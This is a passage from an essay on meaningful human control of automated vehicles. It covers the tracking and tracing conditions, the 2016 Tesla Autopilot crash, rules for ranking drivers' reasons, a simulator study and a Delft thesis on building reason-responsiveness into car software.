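Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, explain why driving automation can both support and restrict a person's autonomy. They separate the freedom to make driving decisions, such as when to overtake, from the freedom to pursue a good life by travelling. Systems that leave some of the driving to people let them keep making driving decisions, but some important gains in the freedom to travel require full automation. For example, a car without pedals can give a blind person much more freedom to visit friends without taking away any driving decisions.

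They add a third kind of autonomy, people's ability to influence public decisions about transport. A town might replace its buses with robotaxis that take each passenger exactly where they want to go. If the town didn't consult its residents, they would have more control over their journeys but no say in how the town's transport works.

Control requires more than reliable results. Suppose two cars bring their owners safely home from work every evening, but one would go to the hospital if its owner asked, while the other can drive only the one route. Their records are identical, but only the first car's behaviour depends on what its owner wants. The claim that automation can increase control should therefore be judged partly by what a system would do if people's reasons changed.

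### The two conditions of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is one such standard. The phrase became popular in debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners feared that putting a person somewhere in the chain of decisions would not prevent mistakes or make anyone accountable. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into a theory with two conditions.

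The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons do. The system includes the vehicle, the driver, the roads, the traffic laws and the companies involved. The relevant people can include lawmakers and road designers. For instance, a car that stops at a red light responds to the intentions of whoever planned the junction.

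The tracing condition requires at least one person or group, among those who design or use the system, to both understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how these two requirements can be split between different parties. A manufacturer may know the limits of its car but pass the responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. The drivers accept the responsibility but overestimate the car, or their own ability to take over from it.

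The tracking condition is relevant to the claim that human control shrinks, and the tracing condition to the claim that responsibility ends up with the wrong person. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat both conditions as matters of degree, so one car can be under meaningful human control to a greater degree than another even if it fully meets neither.

### A driver with working brakes

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the theory to dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or software can drive. In 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car's sensors did not recognise the lorry. The driver had not touched the controls for a long time, despite several warnings. The brakes worked and would have stopped the car if he had pressed them early enough.

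On an ordinary view, the driver had control and failed to use it. The car responded reliably to what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call proximal reasons, immediate intentions such as braking or steering right. It did not respond well enough to a more distal reason, the driver's plan to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry. It also did not detect that the driver was in no position to step in, so it never slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

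Tracing was doubtful too. The driver may not have understood how poorly people supervise such a car, and the name "Autopilot" may have led the driver to underestimate how much supervision the car needed. The manufacturer knew more about the system but held the driver responsible for monitoring it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can produce more meaningful human control if it makes the car respond better to people's reasons. UN Regulation 171 now requires something similar of level 2 cars, which must begin a safe stop when the driver does not respond to repeated prompts. By their reasoning, this rule strengthens human control by having the car do more.

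The theory also allows a vehicle without an override to be under meaningful human control. Suppose a shuttle without pedals runs between a station and a hospital. It stops where passengers ask, yields to pedestrians and avoids streets that the council has closed. Its engineers know which weather makes its sensors fail, keep it off the road on those days, and accept responsibility if they get this wrong. No passenger can overrule it, but it may meet both conditions better than the Tesla did. If the company sent it out in snow without knowing how the software would behave, the shuttle would not meet the tracing condition.

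### Whose reasons come first

People's reasons often conflict, so designers need a way to rank them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale from the most proximal, such as turning the wheel, through plans for the journey to laws and social values. As an example, they give a car two rules:

1. Respond to a reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

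Lucy, one of two fictional drivers used to illustrate the rules, distrusts automation and drives home by hand through thick fog. When she is about to hit a wrecked car she cannot see, her car swerves round it. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car follows the plan.

John reaches the same wreck with his car driving itself. He knows he ought to stop and help but would rather go home, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects both, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest. Here a legal duty to help the victims overrides both John's immediate intention and his plan for the evening.

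Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend that cars treat people like John this way, and they accept that reasonable people will rank reasons differently. But the example shows that the term "human control" is ambiguous. John's car may be under meaningful human control even though John has lost every decision right over it, because the humans in control are the lawmakers. A car that prevents its driver from exceeding the speed limit likewise weakens the driver's control and strengthens the public's. So even if the theory can show that automation has not reduced human control overall, the driver may not have kept any.

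The first rule also assumes that the car correctly identifies the conflict. A car that misreads its radar could ignore the driver when the driver is right, so people still need a way to correct it.

### Measuring meaningful human control

George and colleagues tried to measure this kind of control in their simulator. After each automated run, the 24 drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, for example that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control.

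The data confirmed only one prediction, that drivers would feel less understood the more their steering opposed the software's. Testing 15 links at the usual 5 per cent level would produce 0.75 false positives on average if none of the links were real. The confirmed result had a p-value of 0.001, so it would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

A second link was also statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from what was expected: drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. With a p-value of 0.014, it would not remain significant after the same statistical correction. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions require larger corrections, which may feel more like being in control. If the result is real, a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to their safety.

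Drivers' ratings are also weak evidence about the theory's two conditions. The software followed a fixed path, so a high rating for how well it understood the driver could not show that it tracked the driver's reasons. Drivers reported feeling quite responsible in both control modes, but the researchers had already told them that they would need to intervene. People may accept responsibility because it was assigned to them, whether or not they can fulfil it. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control does not prove that a system meets the conditions.

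In a Delft doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) goes further by trying to build the standard into the vehicle. Interviews with experts on automated vehicles showed that several reasons usually apply to a manoeuvre at once, and that their importance depends on the situation. Suryana puts such reasons into a form that software can process. An added supervisory layer uses them to evaluate the car's possible paths, while the existing software still plans and steers.

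One of the thesis's main examples is a car overtaking a cyclist. The passenger may want to save time, the cyclist needs space, and the law may forbid crossing the centre line. A car that accounts only for collision risk might follow the cyclist for miles, or pass legally but frighteningly close. Evaluating each path against everyone's reasons lets engineers inspect and adjust the compromise, though someone still has to decide how much the cyclist's comfort counts against the passenger's time.

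Suryana also finds that data on drivers' behaviour can show some aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing. This is plausible because a steering sensor records that a driver turned the wheel, not whether the driver understood the system or accepted responsibility for it. The thesis appears to include the same simulator experiment that George and colleagues report, so it does not independently confirm their results.

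In a list of propositions for debate, Suryana claims that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. Some of the simulator drivers did report feeling more responsible when overtaking and less so on a monotonous straight road. If the claim is right, making a car safer will tend to weaken its driver's sense of responsibility. It would be perverse to make the car seem more dangerous to restore that sense, and shifting more responsibility to the manufacturer seems a better response.

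### Can the person be separated from the machine?

Some philosophers of technology object that the idea of meaningful human control assumes a person whose reasons and understanding exist apart from the machine. Suppose a driver overtakes because a light in the mirror shows that the next lane is clear. The light can't move the car by itself, but the driver might not have pulled out without it. If the decision came from both together, it may be a mistake to look for a single human source. Rammert's account of distributed agency supports a similar view.

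The objection also applies to people's abilities. A designer may put a driver in charge because people can pay attention and use good judgement. But the same driver can also get bored, or come to trust the car too much after months of smooth driving. The designer cannot get the strengths without the weaknesses, and the car itself influences which of them the driver shows.

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that the tracing condition requires someone who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, and that this person need not have caused the outcome alone. The head of a surgical team, for example, can answer for an operation that depended on nurses, monitors and an anaesthetist.

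Tracking is harder to defend because technology can shape the reasons that it then responds to. If a manufacturer's app rewards drivers for leaving the assistance system on, a driver may come to want it on all the time, and the car then responds to a wish that the manufacturer helped to create. One test, drawn from theories of personal autonomy, is whether the driver would still endorse the wish after learning where it came from. Neither steering data nor a rating from 1 to 10 can show whether a driver would pass that test.

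The same objection weakens the dilution argument, which assumes that the person had undiluted control before the machine arrived. Someone driving an old car already relies on brakes, mirrors, road signs and the behaviour of other drivers. Lane-keeping assistance replaces some of these dependencies with others. The driver may gain control over the car's position in a strong crosswind but lose some when a camera misreads the road markings.
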